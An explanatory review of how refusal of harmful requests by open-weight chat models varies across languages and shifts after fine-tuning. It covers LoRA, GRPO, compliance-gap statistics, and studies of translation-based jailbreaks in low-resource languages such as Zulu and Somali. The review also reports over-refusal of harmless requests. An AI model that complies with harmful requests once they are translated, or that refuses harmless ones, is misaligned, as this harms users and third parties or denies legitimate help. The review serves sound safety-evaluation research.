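# Measuring how fine-tuning changes refusal and compliance across languages in open-weight chat models

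## Safety training, adapters and reinforcement learning in open-weight models

An open-weight chat model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. Before release, developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Refusal rates often differ between languages, and a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili. People who download a model also fine-tune it, or train it further, to give it a new task, style or language. Fine-tuning can change how often the model refuses, by different amounts in different languages, even when the new training data is unrelated to safety. Researchers measure the change by giving a model the same harmful requests in several languages, before and after fine-tuning, and counting how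 often it refuses and how often it complies.

A company that hosts a model can add filters, monitor use and withdraw the model, but it loses this control once it publishes the weights. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune these open-weight models to remove their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It therefore argued that tests of an open-weight release should cover the modified versions that a malicious party could feasibly make. To test for dangerous knowledge, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the larger model in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and judged that even then it stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.

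That exercise measured how much a model could help an attacker who had already got past its refusals. It did not measure how well the refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning by people who have no wish to remove them, and a developer cannot test versions that do not exist yet. Each additional language also adds combinations to test, so a model that people fine-tune and use in 14 languages has 196 pairings of training language and test language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* that tests in English alone give inadequate assurance about a fine-tuned model.

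### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, which can continue a text but does not consistently answer or decline requests until it has gone through post-training. The public knows little about how most models are post-trained, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data as well as the weights for its Olmo 3 family of models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole process. The reasoning version with 7 billion weights went through three stages of post-training.

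It began with supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given example answers. For each prompt x and example answer y, training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log p(next token of y | x and the tokens so far) over all the tokens of y, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model's own answers are not used. Olmo's developers used about 2.27 million examples, of which 89,642, or 4%, came from three safety datasets. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced one of these, which has 86,759 training items. They include harmful and harmless requests, some direct and some adversarial, and the responses include both refusals and compliant answers. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse too much. The Olmo team took prompts from these datasets and generated the answers with DeepSeek R1, another company's model, so Olmo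 was first trained to refuse by imitating R1's answers.

The second stage was preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The team used 200,000 prompts, 11,881 of them from the safety sets, and took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse from a very small one. The third stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model's safety score rose from 65.8 after the first stage to 67.7 after the second and 70.7 after the third, even though safety was not one of the third stage's domains.

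Very little in this recipe deals with refusing in languages other than English. The supervised data included 98,597 multilingual prompts, but these were for chat and basic language coverage, so refusals in a language such as Swahili have to come largely by transfer from English. That transfer can fall short. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a later and larger model of the same family, on 200 harmful requests. It complied with none of them in English, but with 13.7% of the translated versions on average across dozens of languages.

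OpenAI taught its open-weight models to refuse through deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The training method also seems to affect how refusal works inside the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights to refuse, using plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and preference optimisation. No method managed to spread refusal over many components, fully preserve general ability and leave refusals correctable by small edits all at the same time. Two models that refuse equally often at release may therefore react differently to the same later training.

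### Adapters

Retraining all the weights of a large model takes much more memory than running it. A popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists mostly of large weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a small correction, the adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

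If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so the correction BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the released one. The correction grows as training moves B away from zero. After training, the user can add the correction to W permanently without slowing the model, or keep it as a separate file and swap it for another.

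A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each, so only 131,072 numbers are trained, 0.78% as many as the original matrix holds. Hu and colleagues used r = 4 and put adapters on only some of GPT-3's matrices, which cut the file for a fine-tuned model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, though the user still needs the original model to run it. Files that small are easy to share, and people who share them don't have to repeat the developer's safety tests.

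The rank r sets the adapter's capacity, the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix's output. The learned update BA is multiplied by the scaling ratio α/r, so raising the constant α at a fixed rank strengthens the adapter. At r = 16, for example, raising α from 32 to 128 increases the ratio from 2 to 8, and the same BA changes the weights four times as much. Hu and colleagues noted that, with the usual optimiser, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, the size of each training step.

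*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the update is divided by r. The product BA is a sum of r terms, all of which start with the same expected update. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so adapters of different rank but equal α learn at the same speed early on. Scaling ratios can therefore be used to compare strength fairly only between adapters of the same rank. In the fine-tuning experiments of Hawkins and colleagues, refusals shifted at ratios of both 2 and 8.

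Whether results from adapters carry over to full fine-tuning depends on the setting. Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, using slightly more than two thirds of the computation per pass. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity or when adapters were applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done. These experiments measured prediction error and accuracy in mathematics. They give some reason to expect that LoRA and full fine-tuning have similar side effects on refusals, but they did not test this.

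### Reinforcement learning updates

Supervised fine-tuning needs answers to copy, and somebody or some other model has to write them. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers that the model writes itself. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it served to train a model in mathematics. For one prompt, an update goes like this:

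1. The model writes a group of G different answers.
2. A scorer, either a checking program or another model, gives each answer a reward R.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean reward from each R and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It changes the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

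Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Clipping and a penalty limit how much the model changes. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy, normally the model as it was before this training. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. The penalty is optional, and Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, followed a recent recipe with eight answers per prompt and a penalty weight of zero, so nothing in the objective kept the model near its starting point.

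A group in which every answer earns the same reward has no effect because every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards, if k of G answers are right, the update is the contrast between right and wrong answers multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, the group's standard deviation. For eight answers, this factor is 0.5 at an even split, 0.33 when one answer is right, and 0 when all agree. Two popular variants treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO omits the division in step 3, so lopsided groups count for less, and DAPO discards unanimous groups, as the Olmo 3 team also did.

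The same arithmetic applies when the reward is for safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such run, which used a close relative of GRPO and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. A hypothetical model might refuse a certain request 99% of the time in English and 70% in another language, under a scorer that rewards refusals. If p is the refusal rate, the chance that all eight answers agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, or 92% in English and 6% in the other language. Nearly all of the learning would therefore come from the other language, provided that the training prompts include it. If the model never refused in that language, all eight answers would again agree and nothing would change.

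Chaudhry compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Both used the same prompts, the same checker and LoRA adapters on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. On the main set of synthetic counting problems, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy and supervised fine-tuning 66.9%. Repeating supervised fine-tuning over three rounds, with fresh answers from the improving model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. GRPO also uses failed answers, which supervised fine-tuning discards, and this may explain part of the rest. GRPO did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, since the untrained model already solved 98 of 100 when given 64 attempts at each. Refusals may not behave like counting problems, but if they do, reinforcement learning would mainly shift the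 odds between a refusal and a compliant answer that the model could already produce.

Such a shift needs very little capacity. Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their explanation is that each scored answer provides about one bit of information, so 320,000 answers provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million trainable parameters.

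### Resource levels and red-teaming

Languages differ greatly in how much text and labelled data exist for training. Researchers commonly grade them from 0 to 5, using a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
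|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 1 | Fijian, Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |

The classes describe the data that existed in 2020, not any particular model's training data, but they track ability to some extent. On a professionally translated multiple-choice knowledge test, OpenAI measured its larger open model's score at 85.9% in Spanish (class 5) and 72.3% in Swahili (class 2). The order is only approximate, since the model scored slightly higher in Indonesian (class 3) than in Korean (class 4).

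Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce what its developer meant it to refuse, in order to find weaknesses before others do. People can do it by hand, or researchers can run large sets of prepared requests automatically. Neuwinger and colleagues rate human red-teaming as the best in quality, but native speakers who will do such work are costly and slow to recruit, and it is rarely done at scale in low-resource languages. Machine translation is cheaper, but it usually keeps the English names and references, so it misses the local groups, events and slurs that a native speaker would think of. Well-aligned models often refuse to translate or adapt harmful requests.

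The research literature also leans towards English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded by hand which languages each remaining paper studied. Among papers from 2024, they counted 118 on English alone and 35 on other languages or several at once. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages appeared mostly in large multilingual comparisons, with little analysis of each language.

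Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of English-only papers and the number that cover other languages, and in absolute terms it grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. However, the share of papers that went beyond English stayed close to 23% in both 2023 and 2024, so the two groups were growing at much the same rate. The sample covers only conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which the reviewers chose because they believed them to be the most linguistically diverse in the field, so the imbalance may well be greater elsewhere. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they had studied, while every paper on other languages did. Among leading chat models with a published system report, the reviewers found 20 with broad multilingual support, but the developers of only 5 reported any multilingual safety training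 and red-teaming.

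## How a compliance gap between languages is calculated

A compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The compliance gap for a language is the rate in that language minus the rate in English on the same requests, so a positive gap means that the model complies more often in that language than in English. The gap can be misleading if the translations are poor or if the labels don't distinguish garbled answers from refusals.

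### From request to label

A test starts with the same requests in every language, matched by identifier, so that no language gets an easier set. The worked example below comes from fine-tuning experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, who took 440 English requests on 44 topics from SORRY-Bench, an existing test of refusals. They translated the requests with Google Translate, and native speakers read all 440 in each language and rewrote any whose meaning had changed.

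Translation errors can raise or lower the measured compliance rate. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), which covered the 24 official EU languages, checked 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian and found that 2 had become harmless in translation, which inflated the compliance rate. Poor translation can also make compliance look lower than it is. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), using human translators raised attack success by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu.

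Automatic checks catch some of these problems. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*. In two of the sets, 978 translations failed, and repeated repairs left only four missing. A later screen found that 1.2% of the audited items were still in English although they had passed the format checks. If a request is missing in one language, researchers have to drop it from the others too so that the rates cover the same requests.

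The model then answers each request. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable next token, so one answer per request is enough. At higher temperatures, it picks partly at random and may refuse a borderline request on one attempt but comply on the next, so several answers give a better estimate of how likely it is to comply. Hawkins and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged over three copies of each model, fine-tuned with different random seeds, which evens out some of the randomness in both training and answering.

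Finally, people or judge models label the answers. Hawkins and colleagues translated the non-English answers back into English, and a judge model marked each as compliant or not. In samples of 100 back-translations per language, 91% to 99% kept their meaning in six languages, but only 74% did in Irish and Tagalog. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) had two safety classifiers label each answer and a third model settle disagreements. They also measured how many answers were in the language of the request. A judge that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can create an apparent gap where none exists.

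If a table of the labels has one row per request and one column per language, the average of each column is the compliance rate for that language. The rows show which requests the model treated differently across languages.

### Names and denominators

Studies use different names for the compliance rate. Krasnodębska and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues call it the attack success rate. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses "jailbreak success rate", and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses "unsafe-response rate". The definitions differ in how harmful or complete an answer must be to count, so rates from different studies are only roughly comparable.

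The size of a compliance gap can depend heavily on the denominator used. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with answers labelled by native speakers. GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers to 18% of all requests in English and 41% in Yoruba, a gap of +23 points. The study also reports a "harmful content rate", which divides the number of harmful answers by the number of answers that were not refusals. This rate is 34% in English and 41% in Yoruba. The gap shrinks to +7 points because the model refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and those refusals are excluded. Only the rate over all requests is a compliance rate in the sense used here.

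### The gap before and after fine-tuning

Let C₀(L) be the compliance rate in language L before fine-tuning and C₁(L) the rate afterwards. Then:

G₀(L) = C₀(L) − C₀(English)

G₁(L) = C₁(L) − C₁(English)

ΔG(L) = G₁(L) − G₀(L) = [C₁(L) − C₀(L)] − [C₁(English) − C₀(English)]

The change in the gap, ΔG, is therefore the rise in compliance in L minus the rise in English. Researchers who test only the fine-tuned model get G₁ and may attribute to fine-tuning a gap that already existed. ΔG can be zero even when refusals fall sharply in both languages.

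Each compliance gap is for a single language, and an average across languages can hide large differences between them. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that the released Llama-3.1-8B had a compliance rate of 0.60% in English, 0.65% in German and 34.55% in Latvian, with an average of 10.25% across 12 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, recommends reporting each language separately for a similar reason.

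### A worked example: Gemma-3-1B

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on harmless data in one language at a time. These are its compliance rates at a scaling ratio of 8:

| Fine-tuning language | Evaluation language | Before | After | Rise in points | After ÷ before | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | English | 30.2% | 72.0% | 41.8 | 2.38 | 5.9 |
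| Portuguese | Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% | 42.6 | 3.41 | 7.1 |
| Hindi | English | 30.2% | 76.8% | 46.6 | 2.54 | 7.7 |
| Hindi | Hindi | 16.6% | 42.0% | 25.4 | 2.53 | 3.6 |

The change in the gap, ΔG, can give a different result from the ratio of compliance after fine-tuning to compliance before it. After Portuguese fine-tuning, the gap went from −12.5 to −11.7 points. This ΔG of +0.8 suggests that Portuguese and English lost their refusals about equally, but compliance multiplied by 3.41 in Portuguese and by only 2.38 in English. After Hindi fine-tuning, the gap went from −13.6 to −34.8 points. Compliance therefore rose 21.2 points more in English than in Hindi (ΔG = −21.2), but it multiplied by almost the same factor in both languages.

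The last column uses odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of compliance. The change in the gap on this scale is usually given in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The change is +0.17 for Portuguese, meaning fine-tuning had a slightly worse effect in Portuguese than in English. It is −0.74 for Hindi, meaning the effect was much worse in English than in Hindi.

The choice of scale can therefore change the conclusion, and ratios are the least reliable of the three scales here. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so English compliance, which started at 30.2%, could have multiplied by at most 3.31, less than the Portuguese ratio. Ratios also depend on which outcome is counted. The non-compliance rate fell by 60% in English (from 69.8% to 28.0%) and by 52% in Portuguese (from 82.3% to 39.7%), which makes English look more affected. Log-odds avoid this problem because counting the opposite outcome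 only flips the sign. Percentage-point differences are easier to interpret, since they give the number of extra harmful answers per hundred requests.

In the original study, Hawkins and colleagues compared ratios when they reported that compliance rose more in the fine-tuning language than in English in two thirds of cases. They noted that the other languages usually started from lower compliance rates, which makes a high ratio easier to reach.

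### Sampling error and paired tests

The test requests are a sample of the possible requests, so a rate p measured on n requests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. At p = 0.30 and n = 440, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the margin is ±4.3 points.

ΔG combines four such rates. If their errors were independent, its margin of error would be about 8 points in both Gemma examples. The Hindi figure of −21.2 is well outside that margin, while the Portuguese figure of +0.8 is compatible with no change or with a shift of several points in either direction. Log-odds lead to the same conclusions, but ratios lead to the opposite ones. The Portuguese ratio is 1.43 times the English one, with a 95% range of roughly 1.10 to 1.86, and the Hindi difference disappears. These margins don't include variation between training runs, which three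 runs can estimate only roughly.

Small tests have much wider margins of error. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* recorded no unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 50 ordinary English requests, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers still reached 7.1%.

When the same requests are used in both languages, treating the two compliance rates as independent discards information. Some requests are easy to refuse in any language, and a paired test accounts for this by comparing each request with its translation. Before fine-tuning, Gemma complied with about 133 of the 440 requests in English and 78 in Portuguese, a gap of 12.5 points. An unpaired calculation gives a margin of error of 5.6 points. If Gemma had also complied with all 78 of those requests in English, the paired margin would be 3.1 points.

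The exact McNemar test uses only the requests that the model answered safely in one language and unsafely in the other. If language made no difference, the unsafe answer would be equally likely to be in either language. In the same Llama test, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and between 5 and 8 in each of five other languages. Five unsafe answers in the other language and none in English give a p-value of 0.06, which is suggestive, while eight and none give 0.008.

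Researchers can calculate the margin of error for ΔG with a paired bootstrap. They draw requests at random with replacement, keeping each request's four labels together, then recalculate ΔG and repeat this thousands of times. The margin of error is the spread of the recalculated values.

### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

A model that handles a language poorly may answer in the wrong language, repeat the request or write nonsense. A judge that can only label responses as refusal or compliance will mislabel such text.

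Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models in English and in Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, prepared and verified the Somali versions himself. The models ran at temperature 0 with the same English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". A Claude model labelled the 800 answers as refused, complied or unclear, except for 34 that it declined to judge, which Dahir labelled by hand. Each cell below gives the English count, then the Somali count.

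| Model | Refused | Complied | Unclear | Refusal gap | Compliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 7 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 81 | 93 | +12 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 / 5 | 17 / 4 | 0 / 91 | 78 | −13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 / 25 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 60 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 40 | +10 |

Dahir's main measure is the refusal gap, the English refusal rate minus the Somali one. Because the three labels add up to 100%, the refusal gap equals the compliance gap plus the increase in unclear answers from English to Somali. In percentage points, this is 93 = 12 + 81 for Llama and 78 = −13 + 91 for Aya. Aya almost never refused in Somali, but it also complied less often than in English. If Dahir had counted unclear answers as compliance, Aya's compliance gap would have been +78 points instead of −13.

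Dahir found that only nine of the 30 Somali answers labelled as compliance were coherent passages mainly in Somali, all from Gemma. He also gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, Llama and Aya 2% each, and Qwen none. Most of the missing refusals therefore coincide with a general inability to write useful Somali. Part of the gap may also arise because the English requests came from two public test sets that could have been in the models' training data.

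The same problem can make a model look safer in one language than in another. Anyanwu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 13% of requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, a gap of −12 points, but their annotators judged that the model had understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests models on requests that would shift power, recorded refusal rates of 86% and 48% in Swahili for two models whose Swahili output was unusable, compared with 8% and 18% in English. It excluded both models from its main comparison between languages.

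Fine-tuning makes the label even more important because it can damage a model's general ability. At a scaling ratio of 8, Hindi fine-tuning cut Qwen3-0.6B's compliance in Hindi from 42.3% to 4.8%. Hawkins and colleagues suspected that this very small model was breaking down, since it also complied less with harmless requests, but their two-way label does not distinguish new refusals from garbled answers.

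### Compliance given an English refusal

Some questions are about requests that a model refuses in English but answers in another language. The measure for these is a conditional rate:

P(comply in L | refuse in English) = requests refused in English and complied with in L ÷ requests refused in English

The conditional rate covers only requests that a model refused in English. Llama and Gemma refused every English request in the Somali test, so their conditional rates equal their Somali compliance rates, 12% and 10%. Aya refused 83 requests in English and complied with at most 4 of them in Somali, so its rate is between 0 and 4.8%. The rate can never be negative, and it leaves out the 17 requests that Aya complied with in English. A reader who saw only this rate could think that Somali slightly weakened Aya's safeguards, when Aya's overall compliance was 13 points lower in Somali than in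 English.

Random sampling can also make a gap appear where none exists. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of refusing each request, whatever the language, and otherwise complies. Among the requests it refused in English, it would comply with about 20% in the other language. Asking those same requests in English a second time would give the right baseline, which is also about 20%.

Fine-tuning also changes the set of requests that a conditional rate covers. After Portuguese fine-tuning, the number of English requests that Gemma-3-1B did not comply with fell from about 307 to 123. A conditional rate based on the 123 leaves out the other 184 or so, and the 123 are probably the requests the model is least likely to comply with. The plain gap avoids this problem because both of its rates include all 440 requests.

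### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero in every language, and so no gap. Researchers therefore also need harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones, to measure over-refusal in each language. Neuwinger and colleagues made such pairs by filling the same sentence template with either a harmful or a harmless term. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B each complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts, while Qwen refused 3.5%. The true over-refusal rates are probably somewhat lower, because human raters agreed that a "harmless" request was harmless in only 65% of cases.

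Over-refusal can also vary by language. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused harmless requests too often in all 11 non-English languages they tested, while Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful ones. In Somali, Aya refused 5% of the harmful requests and 34% of the harmless ones, so its refusals can hardly have been a response to harm.

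## Tests of released models in many languages

The most common way to look for compliance gaps is to test models as their developers released them. This requires no training, so one test can cover many models and dozens of languages. Researchers began in 2023 with closed models from OpenAI and have since moved on to open-weight ones.

### The first tests, in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) began *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* with a pilot on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They used Google Translate to put 15 harmful requests into 30 languages, ten each at high, medium and low resource levels. They set a language's level by its share of a large web crawl, and low-resource languages each had a share below 0.1%. About 11% of answers were unsafe in the high-resource languages, compared with 55% in the low-resource ones. However, the pilot was small,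 and its requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose writers had designed them to get past safeguards.

The team then added 300 requests from a red-teaming dataset by Anthropic, another AI company, and had native speakers translate all 315 into nine languages. They called the result MultiJail, and developers still use it. Unsafe answers were much rarer on this larger set, though they still became more common as resource level fell:

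| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Unsafe in at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 27.3% |

Each group in this table averages only three languages, so one language can dominate the average. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the Bengali requests. Without Bengali, its average for the low-resource languages (Swahili and Javanese) falls to about 8.3%, less than for the medium-resource group. The pattern of more unsafe answers in lower-resource languages holds up better for GPT-4, which still averaged 8.9% on Swahili and Javanese.

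Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, found the same weakness with a different set of requests. They machine-translated 520 requests from AdvBench, an existing English test set, into 12 languages and labelled GPT-4's answers by hand. These are the results in English, in the four languages they classed as low-resource, and in Bengali:

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
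|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |

The paper is best known for finding that GPT-4 complied with 79% of requests in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The average compliance rate across the four was 35%. The 79% figure describes the risk from an attacker who can try several languages and keep the best result. Adding languages can raise this figure but not lower it. The Zulu rate is the relevant one for someone who just uses GPT-4 in Zulu.

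The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, yet their averages for low-resource languages were 10% and 35%. The choice of languages probably explains most of that difference. Both studies tested Bengali, and GPT-4's rates for it were almost the same, 12.7% on MultiJail and 13.3% on AdvBench. But Deng and colleagues counted Bengali as low-resource, while Yong, Menghini and Bach counted it as medium-resource. An average for "low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages included.

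GPT-4 refused least often in Hmong, but it complied only about half as often in Hmong as in Zulu. Many of its unclear answers named the language of the request or translated the request into English. An automatic scorer can easily count such an answer as a successful attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), requests translated into low-resource languages had a success rate against three models of 96.0% with one scorer and 2.7% with another.

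OpenAI has long since replaced both of these models, so none of the 2023 rates describes a current system.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) reports the widest recent test, which put harmful requests to ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For the requests that a model had answered safely in English, Migone measured how often it failed to answer safely in the other languages. Each model's average failure rate was between 21.9% and 44.4%.

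The failures were concentrated in some language families, and these were broadly the same for every model. Developers may have neglected the same languages, or machine translation may be worse in those families, producing garbled requests that may draw strange answers a grader marks as unsafe. Migone found that the shared order of the families was confounded with broken translations, so the order alone is weak evidence about safety training. The models also differed in how closely their failures followed that order, and these differences remained significant under every control Migone applied. Broken translations explain these differences less convincingly, because a bad translation should cause trouble for all ten models.

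Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data for AI and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need more of it. In November 2025, the company announced an earlier white paper with nearly the same title, *Global Security Blind Spots*, and named a different lead author, David Harper (Welo Data, 2025). That paper also covers ten models and 79 languages. The two studies may share data, but the company's published figures are for unsafe answers overall, while Migone's are conditional.

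Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) drew its requests from five public test sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail. The company translated them with commercial software, had people check samples, and graded the answers automatically. The roughly 210,000 answers work out to about 266 requests per model in each language. Some requests were harmless or merely controversial, so the company's unsafe rates are not strictly compliance rates.

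Results were worst in the Niger-Congo family (which includes Yoruba and Zulu) and the Nilo-Saharan family. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher there than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If a model gave unsafe answers to 30% of requests in a low-resource Indo-European language, the equivalent rate in the other two families would be 41% to 45%. The company found no meaningful effect from a language's usual word order. It attributed the pattern to how much data each family has. That is plausible, but poor translation could produce much the same pattern.

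In its publicity, Welo Data (2026) emphasised that translation can make a harmful answer four to five times as likely. Its example was hate and discrimination, where unsafe answers rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. This was one of the two best-protected categories in English, so the multiple was calculated from a low starting rate. Across all categories combined, a model's rate of unsafe answers rose by no more than about 25 percentage points.

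Some models in the company's study had a rise of less than 6 points because they gave many unsafe answers in every language, including English. A small rise is reassuring only if the rate of unsafe answers in English is low.

### Why the ranking of models can change

Migone calculated the conditional rate from the same answers under three schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes.

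To see how this can happen, suppose 50 of 100 requests are blatantly harmful and 50 are borderline. In English, Model A answers all 100 safely, while Model B answers only the 50 blatant ones safely. In another language, A complies with 10 of the blatant requests and 30 of the borderline ones, while B complies with 15 of the blatant ones.

| Requests counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All that the model itself answered safely in English | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
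| Only those that both models answered safely in English | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

If each model is judged on the requests it answered safely in English, A looks worse, because its rate includes the borderline requests that B's rate leaves out because B failed them. On the requests that both models answered safely in English, B is worse. Both calculations are correct, but a buyer who saw only one could pick the wrong model.

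Migone's results are therefore better evidence that all ten models have a problem than that one is safer than another. Plain compliance rates do not have this difficulty because they cover every request.

### Averages and worst languages

Cohere, an AI company, trained a family of small open-weight models on 70 languages, and Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, compared them on MultiJail with other models of similar size. They reported both the average share of safe answers over MultiJail's ten languages and the share in each model's worst language. The last column here follows from those two figures:

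| Model | Average, ten languages | Worst language | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 91.1% | 87.0% | 91.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88.7% | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% | 53.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% | 1.6% | 95.2% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 71.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.4% | 27.0% | 37.4% |

Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have almost the same average, but their worst languages are 26 points apart. Qwen3-4B is the most extreme case. It has the highest average in the table across its nine best languages, and a near-total failure in the tenth lowers that average by only 9 points. In a test of 50 languages, the same failure would lower the average by about 2 points, which few readers would notice.

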